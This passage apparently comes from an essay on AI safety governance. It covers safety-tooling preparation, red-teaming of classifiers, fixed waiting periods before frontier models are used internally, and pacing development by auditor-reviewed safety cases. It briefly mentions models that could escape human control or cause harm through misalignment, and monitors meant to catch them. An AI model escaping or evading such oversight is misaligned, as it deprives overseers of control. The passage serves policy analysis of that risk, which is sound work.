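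Hobbhahn largely accepts the objection that better AI will soon make these tools obsolete. He expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to supersede almost all of this preparation. He wants a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of models can help make the next one safer. Even a short-lived pipeline is worth building if it takes few resources to build and the period it covers is important.

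Some of the preparation should also outlast the software. Hobbhahn lists physical security, organizational norms and a company's willingness to provide computing power among the things that AI may not speed up much. A good measure of whether a monitor works could also remain useful after the team replaces the agents that run it. A team short of time could start with these and keep the code around any particular model simple.

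Anthropic's red-teaming system is a pipeline of this kind, and the company has already used it on three generations of classifiers. Its attacks were easy to score because people had designed the questions and could tell whether an attack had worked. The system is weaker evidence for pipelines in areas such as threat modeling, which Hobbhahn expects AI to help with later.

### Waiting before using a new model

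Even with better preparation, safety teams may need more time than the pace of development allows. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

Delaying only the public release does little for this purpose, because a company can keep using the model to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made a related argument for testing models earlier, because misuse, misalignment or theft can cause harm inside a company.

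Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum wait. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The law would initially set the wait at 10 days and might raise it to 90. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to respond to a particular incident.

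Wang would let the developer keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods, and could make a sudden jump in capability when training resumed.

On November 30, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is also short for outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A 14-day wait includes only ten business days.

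Amodei's rule is looser than Wang's in one useful way. During the wait, it bars a company from using the new model to make future models more capable, but as worded it lets safety researchers use the model for their own work, which gives them early access to it.

Delaying engineers' access to a new agent can give safety staff time to prepare. Suppose the invented company from the first section makes its engineers wait to use the agent, while safety staff try it from March 2. Within a week, the safety staff see that the agent will triple the number of RL environments. Deciding, moving people and training them take as long as before, so the larger team is ready on May 11.

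| Length of wait | Engineers start using the agent | Unchecked environments on May 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | March 2 | 1,880 |
| 14 days | March 16 | 1,520 |
| 60 days | May 1 | About 290 |
| 90 days | May 31 | 0 |

With a 60-day wait, the engineers build about 1,700 fewer environments, but the checkers could have handled few of those by May 11. If nobody tries the agent until the wait is over, the company gets the same queue of 2,420 later.

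A waiting period slows capability research less than one might expect, because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The two estimates aren't independent, because both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, and calls this assumption generous.

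These forecasts estimate only the delay in powerful AI's arrival and don't measure whether anyone would be better prepared for it. Lifland sees some value in practicing the technique. A short trial could show whether staff find ways around the rule and how much testing they finish in two weeks. Anthropic started its trial less than a week ago and hasn't published any results.

Waiting has drawbacks beyond lost output. A company that waits alone may lose ground to competitors, and a model that could help fix security flaws goes unused unless the rule allows that use. Ending the wait can also be dangerous if every team switches to the new model on the same day. In QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), two Netflix employees describe a similar problem with freezes on software changes, where the held-back changes all arrive at once when the freeze lifts. A company could reduce this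 risk by giving the model to a few teams at a time.

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay let the company move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues. He didn't say how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway, so the number doesn't show how much the delay helped. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. A delay can therefore help a security team even if it barely slows AI progress.

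### Pacing based on safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. If safety cases set the pace of AI development, a company would have to convince outside auditors before deploying a model that the model would not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors found the argument weak, the company would have to halt development until it had answered their objections. In principle, development would stop for exactly as long as oversight was inadequate.

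Westover doubts that this would work today. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on debatable judgments while companies pressed them to approve. He expects that auditors would often approve dangerous models as safe. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover would object to the rule even if auditors could judge every deployment perfectly. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had deployed anything dangerous. A company that planned to stop only at the last moment might not be able to stop in time, and a sudden stop would leave governments little time to coordinate. The rule could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave. For now, he prefers a blunter limit, such as barring companies from using models less than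 six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they spend on it.

Anthropic's experience with thresholds supports part of Westover's argument. Its tests for biological risk were inconclusive, and its staff felt pressure to reach the convenient conclusion. Outside auditors would have less at stake than employees, but they would still depend on the same tests. But Westover's alternatives are untested, and he acknowledges that companies and governments still need risk assessments to decide how fast to go.

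A fixed wait avoids arguments over whether a model is safe, but it ends on schedule even if testers have just found something alarming. Amodei would therefore let a government agency extend the wait substantially. To decide when to extend it, the agency would have to make the kind of risk judgment that Westover thinks auditors aren't ready to make.
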